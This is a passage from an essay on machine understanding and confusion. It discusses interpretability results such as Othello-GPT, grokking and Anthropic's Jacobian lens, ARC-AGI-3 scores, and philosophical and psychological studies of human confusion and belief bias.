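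Both teams also edited the model's internal board. Li's team changed a disc from black to white, and Nanda's team erased a disc from an earlier move. The model then produced moves that were legal on the altered board and illegal on the real one. This is the strongest evidence in the Othello work, because it shows that the model uses its internal board to choose moves. The edits also resemble a test of Woodward's question, "What if things had been different?" A lookup table of past games could not be edited this way, because it would have no separate entry for each disc.

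The model's training games affected what it learned. A version trained on random computer-generated games relied only on the squares that made a move legal. Another version, trained on championship games, also relied on squares far from the move, as strong players do. Yuan and Søgaard reported in 2025 that several newer and larger models trained on the same task developed very similar internal boards.

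However, Nanda's team also found that Othello-GPT relied less on its internal board in the last few moves of a game. They suggested that when few squares are left, a simple rule of thumb gives nearly the same answer with less computation. Lin and colleagues found more such rules in 2024. One updated certain squares only if someone had played A4 and particular neighbouring squares were occupied. Some of the model's units tracked how far the game had progressed and made the model more likely to choose edge squares late in the game, when such moves are more common. Othello-GPT therefore keeps an internal board but also uses shortcuts that would work badly in an unusual game.

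A person may also stop thinking carefully near the end of an easy game. But a person who notices something odd can go back to looking at the board, and nobody has shown that Othello-GPT can do this.

### A map of Manhattan with impossible streets

Othello-GPT's shortcuts did little harm because its moves were still nearly always legal. Keyon Vafa and colleagues showed in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) that a model can make almost perfect predictions without a coherent picture of the world.

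Researchers trained language models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. Each model had to produce the turns between a starting point and a destination. Some models learned from the shortest routes, some from slightly less efficient routes, and some from random wandering. All of them chose a legal next turn almost every time. Probes could read the taxi's current intersection from the shortest-route model's internal numbers about 90% of the time. By the standards of the early Othello work, this would be good evidence of an internal map.

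Vafa's team then tested whether the map was consistent. If two routes lead to the same intersection, the same turns should be possible afterwards. If they lead to different intersections, some continuation should be possible after one but not the other. The models that had learned from efficient routes often failed these tests. The researchers also reconstructed the map that each model's routes implied. These maps contained streets that don't exist, some with impossible orientations and others that passed over other streets.

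The mistakes mattered when a model had to take a detour. When the researchers forced one model to take a different legal turn at about 1% of the steps, the share of valid journeys fell from almost 100% to about two-thirds. A taxi driver who knew Manhattan would take another street. The model trained on random wandering coped much better with detours, probably because it had seen many more ways of getting from one place to another. Similarly, in Othello, a model trained on random games had a coherent board by the same tests, while one trained on real championship games did not.

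These results weaken the case for inferring understanding from probes. A probe can show that the model contains information about the taxi's position, but not that the model connects positions the way the streets do. The editing experiments are better evidence, though they covered only some changes to some boards. A model can also apparently learn a worse map from expert routes than from aimless ones, because experts rarely go anywhere unusual. Most human writing is more like the expert routes than the aimless ones.

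### Principles: addition on a circle

A network that has found a principle no longer needs to remember each case. The clearest example is modular addition, which is addition on a loop. On a 12-hour clock, five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, so 9 + 5 = 2. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer network on sums like this, using a loop of 113 positions numbered 0 to 112. On that loop, 55 + 71 = 13, because 126 is 13 more than 113. They gave the network sums with their answers but no explanation of addition.

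The model first memorized the examples, soon getting almost all of them right but doing badly on sums the researchers had held back. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on the new sums rose sharply to nearly 100%. Researchers call this grokking. A researcher had discovered it in earlier work, after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

Nanda's team found that the network had learned to treat each number as a rotation, with a full circle divided into 113 steps of about 3.19 degrees. To add 55 and 71, the network in effect turns 175.2 degrees and then another 226.2, for a total of 401.4. Since a full turn returns to the start, this is the same as turning 41.4 degrees, or 13 steps. The network doesn't need to divide by 113 to find the remainder, because rotating past a full circle gives the same result.

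A network can't literally turn anything, but it can store an angle as a pair of numbers, its cosine and sine, which give a point's horizontal and vertical position on a circle. It can then combine two angles, a and b, with formulas found in school trigonometry:

cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a × cos b + cos a × sin b

Finally, the network scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the combined rotation. The right answer, 13, is at an angle of zero and scores 1. But its neighbours 12 and 14 are 3.19 degrees away and score 0.998, so a small error could give one of them the highest score.

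To avoid this, the network does the same sum on five circles that turn at different speeds and adds the scores. Two circles are enough to show why this works, one turning at the normal speed and the other 20 times as fast. On the fast circle, 14 is 63.7 degrees away from 13 and scores only 0.44. The number 30 ends up almost exactly where 13 does on the fast circle and scores 0.998, but it scores only 0.59 on the slow circle. Adding the two scores gives 2 for 13, about 1.44 for 14 and about 1.58 for 30, so the right answer now has the highest score by a clear margin.

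Researchers call a group of parts that performs a computation like this a circuit. To see how it developed, Nanda's team switched it off at different points in training, and in separate tests switched off everything else. The circuit had formed gradually while the network still relied on memorized answers. The sudden improvement came only later, as the network lost those answers. It lost them because training penalized large values in its adjustable numbers, and a compact rule incurred a smaller penalty than a long list of answers. Without this penalty, the sudden improvement didn't happen.

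Beckmann and Queloz argue that this circuit meets the main philosophical conditions for explanatory understanding. It resembles EQUATION more than LOOK-UP, since one short procedure replaces a table of 12,769 sums. But it shares EQUATION's limitation, because the number 113 is built into the circles and the network cannot take a different one as input. A child who understands clocks can say what would happen if a day had 10 hours, whereas this network would need more training. It therefore understands, at most, addition on one particular loop.

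### Predicting orbits without gravity

It is less clear whether larger networks find principles in this way. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues tested whether one would find Newton's law of gravitation. They trained a network of the kind used in language models on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems. It learned to predict a planet's next position very accurately, as astronomers before Newton could do with Kepler's laws.

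Newton's achievement was to explain the orbits by a force between two masses, m₁ and m₂, at a distance r:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

In Newton's law of gravitation, G is a constant, and doubling the distance between two objects makes the force between them four times weaker. The same law applies to falling apples and tides, so someone who has found it can do much more than predict orbits.

The researchers trained the network a little further to predict the forces acting on planets. This should have been easy if the network had been using something like Newton's law, but its predictions were poor. The researchers also used a program that searches for a simple formula to fit a set of numbers. For the network's forces, the program produced complicated formulas that made no physical sense, with a different one for each sample of solar systems. The program recovered Newton's law when given forces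 from a method that had access to the true state of each system.

The network had probably learned to extend a curve. A planet's recent positions reveal a lot about its next one, so a network can predict positions well without learning about masses and forces. It may still have learned some other principle, since Kepler's laws predict orbits without using force. The team found something similar in a model trained on Othello. When they adapted it to new tasks, it often treated two different boards as the same if they allowed the same next moves. Both networks had learned the distinctions that mattered for their training task, but could lack others that a person would consider central to the subject.

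### What 2025 and 2026 research found in large models

Researchers at Anthropic have traced how Claude 3.5, a model built for general use, adds 36 and 59. One part of the model estimates that the answer is around 92. Other parts use an exact rule to work out that the last digit must be 5. The model combines the two to get 95. The parts that find the last digit resemble the circles in the small network, because they also add numbers around a loop.

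Something similar happens with facts. When Claude 3.5 completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one path responds to "plays" and "sport" and makes every sport more likely. Another responds to the name and makes basketball more likely than other sports. Neither path alone is all of what we mean by knowing what Jordan plays.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something that might connect these separate processes. They worked at Anthropic and studied its newer models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they looked for an internal pattern that would make the model more likely to produce that word, either immediately or later in the text. To do this, they calculated how a small change to the vector at one layer, h, would affect the vector at the final layer, and averaged the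 effect over a thousand texts:

J = average of (∂h_final / ∂h)

Combining J with the step that turns final vectors into words gives, for any vector, a list of the words it tends to make the model produce. This method is called the Jacobian lens because J is a table of effects, known in mathematics as a Jacobian. J is averaged over many texts because the aim is to find what the model could put into words in general, rather than what it is about to write.

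For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answered 8. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the "spider" pattern for the "ant" pattern, the answer changed to 6. If the model had memorized that web-spinning animals have eight legs, the swap should have made no difference.

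The researchers repeated the experiment with 50 questions that required an unstated intermediate step. Swapping that step produced the expected new answer in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and on the larger Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the animals took effect earlier in the network than swapping the numbers directly. This suggests that the model first identified the animal and then worked out how many legs it has, and that the effect did not just come from a trace of the number 8 in the "spider" pattern.

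The model could also use a single pattern to answer several questions. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that replacing the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" changed the capital, language, continent and currency that the model gave. This is close to what philosophers mean by seeing how things hang together, because one change had the right consequences for several questions. But across 192 tests with countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded only 76 times, and 101 times when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best with countries and worst with numbers. The failures may mean that the model keeps separate records for different questions, or that the lens didn't find the pattern the model was using.

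In one experiment, researchers gave a model passages in Spanish and swapped its "Spanish" pattern for "French". The model then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when a French sentence had been inserted. Every task depended on the passage's language, but the model used one representation to answer questions about the language and something else to write in it.

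Gurnee and colleagues compare the lens's patterns to a workspace that many processes can read from and write to. The workspace holds about 25 patterns at a time and accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's internal numbers. When the researchers suppressed its strongest patterns across enough layers, accuracy on questions with an unstated step fell almost to zero. The model could still write fluently, classify the mood of a text and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Performance on school mathematics problems fell less when the model could write out its working, perhaps because the written text could then hold what the workspace normally held.

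The swaps, like the edits to the Othello board, are stronger evidence than a probe alone. But the lens finds only patterns that correspond to a single token, and some of its lists make no sense to a human reader. It also shows which concepts are active but not how they are related, so a list containing "dog", "man" and "bite" wouldn't show who bit whom.

Most of this evidence comes from a company studying its own products, though it has released code so others can use the method on open models. *J-Space*, an explainer published on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model. Dehaene and Naccache, the neuroscientists who wrote *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), questioned one of the researchers before publication, and the report changed partly in response. The comparison with a workspace comes from a theory of human consciousness, but Gurnee and colleagues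 take no position on whether Claude experiences anything.

### Finding a new rule on the spot

Every circuit described so far formed during training. A person who understands principles can also find new ones when a situation requires it, as when someone works out an unfamiliar card game by watching a few rounds. Beckmann and Queloz call this fluid understanding, and they call understanding that was fixed during training crystallized. As a test of fluid understanding, they cite a series of puzzles called ARC-AGI. In its early versions, a system saw a few pairs of coloured grids and had to find the rule that turned one into the other, such as that blue squares fall until they hit a red one. They wrote that this was usually harder for language models than for people.

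More recent results have made that judgement out of date. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a harder version, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, so a player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. People can solve all the games. The score also depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people, so a score of 50% doesn't mean it solved half the games.

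When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best score by a leading model was 0.50%. The foundation reported 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. In September, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra on its standard harness. Van Duijn and colleagues explain that a harness is the computer code around a model that builds its prompts, keeps track of the situation and passes its actions to the outside world. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing the information available to the model as it plays. The foundation treats 62.7% as the fair comparison with other models.

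These scores are good evidence against the claim that language models can only apply rules they learned in training. A lookup table of old games would be of little use in a new one, and a player that acted at random would need too many actions. A system playing one of these games also has to learn how its actions change the situation, so a high score is evidence of the kind of world model that Richens and colleagues describe.

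But the scores don't show how Astra finds the rules. It might form a general idea of how the game works, or it might quickly try many specific guesses and keep the ones that work. No published study of Astra's internal workings during these games distinguishes the two. The games are also small, with rules that stay the same and a result that shows whether the player has succeeded. Doctors and historians often get no such signal. The foundation does not claim that Astra is an AGI.

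The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% also raises Chen and colleagues' question of which system is supposed to understand. The same trained model produced both scores, but with different help in keeping track of what had happened. Someone who plays chess badly without a board may play well with one, and it would be odd to say that the board understands chess. The higher score probably means that the model could already find most of the rules but lost track of them, though the model and harness achieved that score together.

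### Rules and shortcuts in one system

The procedures inside a language model are not all of one kind, so finding a few of them does not reveal what the rest are like. Beckmann and Queloz describe a model as a "motley mix" of mechanisms, from memorized passages to general rules, which work at the same time and often without central control. In 2025, Merullo and colleagues partly separated these mechanisms by removing the parts of a model that mattered only for particular inputs. The model then recited memorized text less and did worse at answering factual questions from memory, but it largely kept its ability to reason logically and to answer questions about a text in front of it.

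A model can contain the right rule and still not follow it. Researchers have found a circuit that handles the logical form of simple arguments, such as "All A are B, all B are C, so all A are C". But when the sentences are absurd, for example if they imply that apples are institutions, other parts of the model that respond to the content can override this circuit. The model is then less likely to accept a valid argument, so the question of whether it understands logic has no simple answer.

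A failure that looks like a lack of understanding can also turn out to be something narrower. Keller and Eisenmann describe tests of whether a model can track what other people believe. In one, a person finds a bag labelled "chocolate" that contains popcorn. GPT-3.5, an older model, correctly answered that she would expect chocolate. But Ullman showed in 2023 that it often gave the same kind of answer when the bag was transparent and she could see the popcorn. It seemed to have learned the puzzle rather than anything about beliefs. In 2025, however, Pi and colleagues found that many such errors disappeared when the question stated that people can see into a transparent bag, so part of the problem was what the model knew about bags.

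Beckmann and Queloz conclude that even broad success can't show whether a model relies on a few unifying principles or on many shortcuts. This is true for ordinary cases, but the forced detours in Manhattan exposed the shortcuts without anyone looking inside the model. A good test of understanding should therefore include cases where the rule and the likely shortcut give different answers. If researchers can also find and edit the relevant representation, as they did with the Othello board, they can check whether the model gave the right answer for the right reason.

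Such tests have to be done task by task, since a model that represents an Othello board accurately may have no coherent map of Manhattan. Even within one subject, a model can do well on one task and badly on another. It may correctly represent how narrowed airways lower the oxygen in the blood, yet judge how urgent a case is partly by how calmly the patient describes it. Someone would have to test both abilities to find out whether the model understands asthma well enough to advise her.

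## What human confusion is

Suppose prices in a country rose by 8% last year and by 4% this year. A shopper who has no idea how fast prices are rising is ignorant. If she thinks they rose by 6% this year, she has a false belief. If she notices that bread went up by 10% and concludes that everything did, she has made a faulty inference. If she reads that inflation has halved and can't see why her shopping isn't cheaper, she is confused, because she treats the level of prices and how fast they rise as the same thing. Prices rose more slowly this year, but they still rose, so shopping that cost £100 two years ago and £108 a year ago costs about £112 now.

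Telling the shopper that the figure is 4% and not 6% corrects her false belief but not her confusion, because she may know every published figure and still misread the next one. She lacks a distinction, and she can't look it up as she could a figure she knew she didn't have, because she doesn't notice that anything is missing. The four often occur together, since confusion tends to produce false beliefs and bad inferences. This shopper, for example, will probably expect next year's prices to be lower too.

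### Two ants called Charley

The best-known philosophical example of confusion comes from Camp (2002). Fred buys an ant colony from a pet shop owner, who tells him that the colony contains many small ants and only one big one. He decides to call the big ant Charley. The colony actually contains two big ants, A and B, but Fred never notices.

Suppose Fred says "Charley is eating" when Ant A is eating and Ant B is not. The sentence would be true if "Charley" meant Ant A and false if it meant Ant B, but Fred's use of the name favours neither ant. Camp concludes that Fred's statements about Charley are neither true nor false, even "Charley is an ant". Camp still thinks Fred can reason well. If Fred believes that all ants have six legs and that Charley is an ant, he is right to infer that Charley has six legs.

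The philosopher Hartry Field had proposed a less drastic view in 1973. On his account, a sentence is true if it would be true whichever ant the name stood for, false if it would be false either way, and neither otherwise. "Charley is an ant" is then true, "Charley weighs over 100 kg" is false, and only sentences such as "Charley is eating" are neither. A drawback is that "Charley is Ant A" is also neither, although many people would want to call it false.

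Field's own example was the word "mass" in physics before Einstein. Relativity allows us to define two quantities that the word might have stood for. An object's rest mass, m₀, is the same at any speed, while its relativistic mass, m, grows with its speed, v:

m = m₀ / √(1 − v²/c²)

Newtonian physicists held that momentum is mass times velocity, which is exactly right only for relativistic mass. They also held that mass doesn't depend on speed, which is right only for rest mass. The two quantities differ by 25% at 60% of the speed of light, but by less than one part in a trillion at the speed of a passenger jet, so nobody had any reason to separate them. "A cannonball has more mass than a musket ball" is true whichever quantity "mass" refers to, so on Field's account it was simply true.

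Frost-Arnold and Beebe, in *Confused Terms in Ordinary Language*, told Fred's story to 214 students and asked them about sentences containing "Charley". Of the 79% who understood that the two ants were different, 82% called "Charley is an ant" true, which fits Field's view better than Camp's. They had much more trouble with "Charley is eating now" when only Ant A was eating. About a third said it was both true and false, 27% didn't know, 21% said true, 19% said neither and 1% said false. A survey can't settle what a confused name means, especially since some students called "Charley is Charley" true without calling its denial false. But it suggests that ordinary speakers also find such statements hard to classify.

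Yesterday Ant A ate only a grape and Ant B ate only a raisin. Fred saw both meals, so he concludes that Charley ate a grape and a raisin, though no ant ate both. Fred has a single mental file that receives information from both ants, so MacFarlane, in *The Logic of Confusion*, thinks it is wrong to say that he used one name in two senses. To do that, he would need two files and a habit of putting information in the wrong one.

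Camp tries to explain why Fred's reasoning is good by imagining two advisers, Sam, who takes "Charley" to mean Ant A, and Sal, who takes it to mean Ant B. Camp thinks good reasoning preserves whatever is useful in their advice. MacFarlane finds a flaw in Camp's rules for combining their answers. Sam and Sal would both reject "Charley ate a grape and a raisin", but the rules record a yes for it as well as a no. MacFarlane tentatively suggests checking the argument from each perspective separately. If "Charley" means Ant A, the premise about the raisin was false, and if it means Ant B, the premise about the grape was false. On either reading, Fred didn't go from true premises to a false conclusion. This seems the better account because it explains how someone can reason without error and still be badly wrong.

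Philosophers disagree about whether Fred just has the false belief that Ant A is Ant B. Camp and Ruth Millikan object that he can't believe this, because he has no thought of Ant A separate from his thought of Ant B. Unnsteinsson (2016), in *Confusion is corruptive belief in false identity*, replies that Fred can hold the belief implicitly, and that we can describe it in our terms even if he can't put it in his. Unnsteinsson also points out that people can make the opposite mistake, as Lois Lane does when she takes Superman and Clark Kent for two men. Even if Unnsteinsson is right, Fred's belief is unusual, since he has never considered it and couldn't state it if asked.

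### Overrating one's own understanding

As mentioned earlier, people think they understand helicopters until they have to explain one. This finding comes from a 2002 study by Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure. Participants saw examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding on a seven-point scale, then used the scale to rate how well they understood 48 items, such as zips and can openers. They wrote step-by-step explanations of four of these, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. People overrated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or how to cook pasta, so the effect isn't just general overconfidence.

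The effect has held up in later work, but it can be small. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, ran three preregistered experiments. In the first, 240 people rated their understanding of a device at 3.99 out of 7 on average before trying to explain it and 3.60 afterwards. In the second, average ratings fell by 0.36 for the device people had explained and by 0.44 for devices they hadn't. Ratings also fell by 0.19 among people who only copied out a description of a bedroom. About half of the drop therefore seems to come from rating oneself twice. The rest can't come only from finding gaps in one's knowledge of the device explained, because explaining one device, such as a zip, also made people less sure about others, such as a helicopter. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, also found the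 illusion for devices, in three preregistered studies with 607 people.

Another criticism is that people answer the first question with the wrong kind of knowledge in mind. Someone who has used a zip daily for 30 years knows what it does, and may rate herself highly for that. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, asked some of their 83 students to rate specifically how well they understood the physical workings of each device. The illusion then shrank for the zip and disappeared for a hand-operated air pump. Zemla and Corral (2024), in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, showed 329 students pictures of 41 devices, either whole or with their parts exposed. Students who saw whole devices rated their understanding at 5.37 on average, and those who saw the parts at 4.22.

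If this criticism is right, the ratings are a clearer example of confusion than they would be under Rozenblit and Keil's interpretation. Someone who overestimates a skill only has a false belief about themselves, but these students would be confusing what a device does with how it does it. Some may not have been confused, since "How does this work?" often means "Which button do I press?" That explanation is less plausible for the original study, whose participants had already seen what a deep explanation looked like. Rozenblit and Keil also found the illusion for earthquakes and tides, which have no purpose, so people can't have mistaken knowing their purpose for knowing how they work.

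### False accounts of one's own reasons

People also make mistakes about why they did something. In a study Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, 52 people examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the researchers asked whether position could have influenced them, virtually everyone denied it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often have no direct access to the causes of their choices and give reasons that seem plausible instead.

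Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in 2014 that the shoppers may have been right to deny that they chose by position. If they looked at the stockings from left to right and switched whenever the next pair seemed no worse, they would tend to choose a pair on the right even though position wasn't their reason. The experiment doesn't rule this out, so on its own it is weak evidence that people invent their reasons.

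Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues found stronger evidence in 2005. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. In some trials, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed no more than about a quarter of these switches. In the other cases, they explained a choice they hadn't made, and sometimes cited details that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. Those details can't have been why they chose the other face. The experiment shows that people can make up a reason without noticing, but not how often they do so when nobody is tricking them. When they do, they mistake a reason that would justify the choice for the reason they made it.

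### Reasoning towards a wanted conclusion

The psychologist Ziva Kunda argued in 1990 that what people want to be true affects which memories and rules of inference they use when they reason. They can't believe whatever they like, because they try to build a case that would convince an impartial observer. But they may then mistake the result for an impartial judgement.

Dan Kahan and colleagues tested this with 1,111 American adults and a small table of invented results. In one version, the rash improved in 223 of the 298 patients who used a new skin cream and got worse in the other 75. It improved in 107 of the 128 who didn't use the cream and got worse in the other 21. These results count against the cream, because 75% of the patients who used it improved, compared with 84% of those who didn't. The cream can still appear to work, because 223 is by far the largest number in the table.

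Other participants saw the same numbers labeled as the results of a study of whether banning concealed handguns reduced crime. People who were good with numbers usually did better than others on the skin cream problem. On the gun problem, they did much better when the correct answer suited their politics, probably because they accepted their first impression if they liked it and did the division if they didn't. Kahan and colleagues also reported that this political gap was widest among people who were best with numbers, but attempts to replicate that finding have had mixed results.

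The cause could be what people want, what they already believe, or both. Someone who already thinks that gun bans work has some reason to check a surprising result more carefully, whether or not she hopes it is wrong. The experiment doesn't separate these causes, but it does show that people applied two standards of evidence to the same numbers. Someone who does this without noticing is confused in the second sense of the definition, because she is relying on ideas that don't fit together.

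### Whether confusion requires understanding

A person can confuse two things only if they already have some idea of them. Students can easily mix up mitosis and meiosis halfway through a biology course, but not before they have heard of either.

Camp gives the example of someone who understands the word "flush" so poorly that he combines a premise from a poker manual with one from a home medical guide. He might conclude that five hearts are a symptom of fever. MacFarlane says this person is using the word like a parrot, without knowing what it means. Fred, by contrast, knows that ants eat and move about, that an ant can't be in two places at once, and that what Charley ate yesterday is no longer in the box today. His mistake is serious only because he draws so many sensible conclusions from it.

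LOOK-UP, the stored list of falling distances, has nothing comparable, because it has no ideas to run together. Suppose whoever compiled it dropped a steel ball for some measurements and a feather for others, so that it gives 19.6 metres for two seconds and 3 metres for three. A reader will see at once that these entries don't fit together. But the table has no expectation that a longer fall should cover a greater distance, and it never uses one entry to draw a conclusion about another. The person who compiled it may have been confused, but the table itself only contains wrong entries.

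Confusion may require very little understanding. Unnsteinsson describes a dog chasing two similar rabbits that change places behind a rock, so the dog follows them as if they were one. The dog can do this without a concept of identity, but it has to keep track of a rabbit it can't see and expect it to come out on the other side, which is already some grasp of how one event depends on another.

Learning can create confusion. A young child who thinks of air as empty space just has a false belief. A student who learns that air is matter may keep the old idea alongside the new one, and the two can conflict. Scientific American describes a study in which Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel tested 150 college students on 200 statements, some of which were scientifically true but intuitively false, or the reverse. Students were slower and less accurate on these than on statements where science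 and intuition agreed.

A harder case for the claim is a filing program that merges the records of two patients called Smith. The program then has one file with information from two sources, which is how MacFarlane describes Fred. It might print a dose based on one patient's weight and the other's kidney function. If having such a file is all there is to confusion, the program is confused even though it understands nothing.

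Perhaps the difference is that Fred uses what he knows about Charley to work out what to expect, while the filing program only stores and prints information. Some of what Fred sees could therefore surprise him, such as Charley appearing on both sides of the box within a second. But a programmer could add a check that stops the program when a patient has two dates of birth, and then add more checks until the program draws many conclusions from its records. There is no sharp boundary, but at some stage it would be reasonable to call the program confused, and by then it would also seem more reasonable to say that it understood something about patients.

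Calling a system confused is more useful if it means more than that its outputs are inconsistent. We could use the word for any inconsistency, but then a railway station with two clocks that disagree would be confused, and saying so would add nothing to saying that the clocks show different times. When we say that Fred has confused two ants, we predict a whole pattern of mistakes. He will think that Charley eats twice as much as a normal ant, and that Charley is still healthy if Ant A dies. We also predict that these mistakes will all start to disappear once he learns that there are two ants, whereas a railway worker has to correct each clock separately.

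This suggests a test for confusion that doesn't depend on what a system is made of. By this test, a system is confused if many of its errors come from using one idea for two different things, and if distinguishing them would remove those errors together. Inconsistent outputs are a reason to run the test, but they aren't enough to show that the system is confused.

It also affects what "less confused than people" would mean. LOOK-UP and a stone are both less confused than any human being, but freedom from confusion is an achievement only for something that has ideas and could have conflated them. Anyone who holds that a machine understands nothing should therefore describe its mistakes as something other than confusion.

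### How people deal with confusion

A confused person can't set out to correct her confusion, because she hasn't noticed it. She usually notices only after something goes wrong, such as a failed explanation or a prediction that doesn't come true. *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* (Heck, 2026) recommends that scientists use preregistration, in which they commit to their predictions and methods beforehand, and formal models, which require them to state their assumptions exactly. Both make it harder to overlook a failure. Other people can do something easier and try to explain something, and the experiments by Meyers and colleagues suggest that it hardly matters what they explain.

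Once people notice that something is wrong, they still have to work out which distinction they are missing. It helps to find a case where one of the two things they have confused changes and the other stays the same. Early investigators of heat often failed to distinguish how hot something is from how much heat it has absorbed, and the two usually rise together. In the 1760s the chemist Joseph Black studied melting ice, which absorbs a great deal of heat without getting any warmer. The heat needed to melt a kilogram of ice would warm a kilogram of water by about 80 degrees Celsius. Anyone with a single idea for both quantities would have to say that the ice was getting hotter and that it wasn't, a contradiction that disappears once the two are distinguished.

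Most people never do this work themselves. They rely on what Keil (2003) calls a division of cognitive labour, in which each person understands a little and knows roughly whom to ask about the rest. *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (Keil, 2010) argues that scientists may also have gaps in their individual understanding, and that science succeeds largely because they have learned to draw on what other people understand. A person's confusion about zips does little harm when other people can make and repair them.

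This arrangement only works if people accept correction. In an earlier study by Meyers's group, *Inducing feelings of ignorance makes people more receptive to expert economist opinion*, people who had just failed to explain an economic issue changed their opinions more when they heard what most economists thought than when they heard that most of the public thought the same. Failing to explain how a helicopter flies had a similar effect. But making people aware of their ignorance doesn't always make them easier to persuade. *Revealing the Illusion of Explanatory Depth Can Hinder Persuasion* reports an experiment in which an argument about a political policy was less effective when people tried to explain the policy before reading it. The researchers had expected the argument to be more effective.

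Relying on others can also hide confusion. Zemla and Corral review research finding that people rate their own understanding of something more highly when they hear that scientists understand it, or when they have internet access. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* raises the same concern about AI systems, because people may count answers that are so easy to get as their own knowledge. Colleagues also can't correct a confusion they all share. A friend who saw both of Fred's ants at once could quickly correct him, but a physicist who was confused about mass in 1850 had nobody to ask because other physicists were confused in the same way.

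## How machine errors compare with human confusion

Language models learn mostly from what people wrote, and they pick up people's confusions along with their knowledge. They also make mistakes that few people would, perhaps because they learn in such a different way. Like people, they sometimes give false accounts of how they reached an answer. The previous section's test for confusion, whether separating two conflated ideas would remove many errors at once, helps sort these errors.

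*CogGym* (2026), a benchmark built from published psychology experiments, gives a rough overall measure of how closely models resemble people. Researchers repeated 15 of the experiments with new participants, then compared the average answers of both the new participants and the models with the original averages, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The new participants scored 0.84 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.62, so the model's answers were much like the original participants', though not as close as the new participants' were. Because matching people includes matching their mistakes, a lower score doesn't mean the model reasoned worse.

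### Judging an argument by its conclusion

People are more likely to accept an argument if they believe its conclusion, even when the conclusion doesn't follow. Psychologists call this belief bias. For example, people tend to accept arguments like "All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore roses are flowers." They tend to reject "All insects need oxygen. Mice need oxygen. Therefore mice are insects," although it has the same invalid form. In a 1983 study by Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard, people accepted 71% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions but only 10% of those with unbelievable ones. For valid arguments, the figures were 89% and 56%.

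Andrew Lampinen and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models have a similar bias, both with arguments of this kind and in a puzzle about which cards to turn over to check a rule. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) tested 14 newer models on 160 arguments and measured how much more accurate each model was when logic and believability favoured the same answer than when they conflicted. Twelve models showed some bias, and the average gap was 10.8 percentage points. The gap was under 2 points in the four most accurate models, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro.

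The average is hard to interpret because Poddar and colleagues counted nonsense conclusions as unbelievable. Their totals imply that 58 of the 78 arguments in the "conflict" group were valid. A program that called every argument invalid would get 26% of the conflict group and 78% of the other group right, so it would seem to have a belief bias of 52 points. Llama 3.2 3B had the largest measured bias, at 46.9 points, but it recognized only 16% of valid arguments and so behaved much like that program. The results for the best models are more trustworthy because those models got at least 97% of each group right.

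*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) avoids this problem by measuring the effect of plausibility separately for valid and invalid arguments. When Qwen2.5-32B had to answer at once, it recognized every valid argument with a plausible conclusion but only 61% of those with an implausible one. It rejected 98% of invalid arguments with implausible conclusions and 68% of those with plausible ones. The average of the two gaps is 35 points, and it fell to about 10 when the model wrote out its reasoning first. For Qwen3-14B, the average fell from 21 to just over 1. The same calculation gives 47 points for the people in the 1983 study, though they judged different arguments.

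The researchers also looked inside the models for the cause. In each model, they found one direction that separated arguments it judged valid from those it judged invalid, and another that separated statements it judged true from those it judged false. In the two models they studied most closely, the similarity between these directions was between about 0.5 and 0.64, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. As a check, they compared the validity direction with one for whether a request was harmless, and the two were nearly unrelated. Pushing a model along the truth direction could change its judgment of whether an argument was valid, and pushing it along the validity direction could change its judgment of whether a statement was true. Models whose truth and validity directions were more alike tended to show more belief bias.

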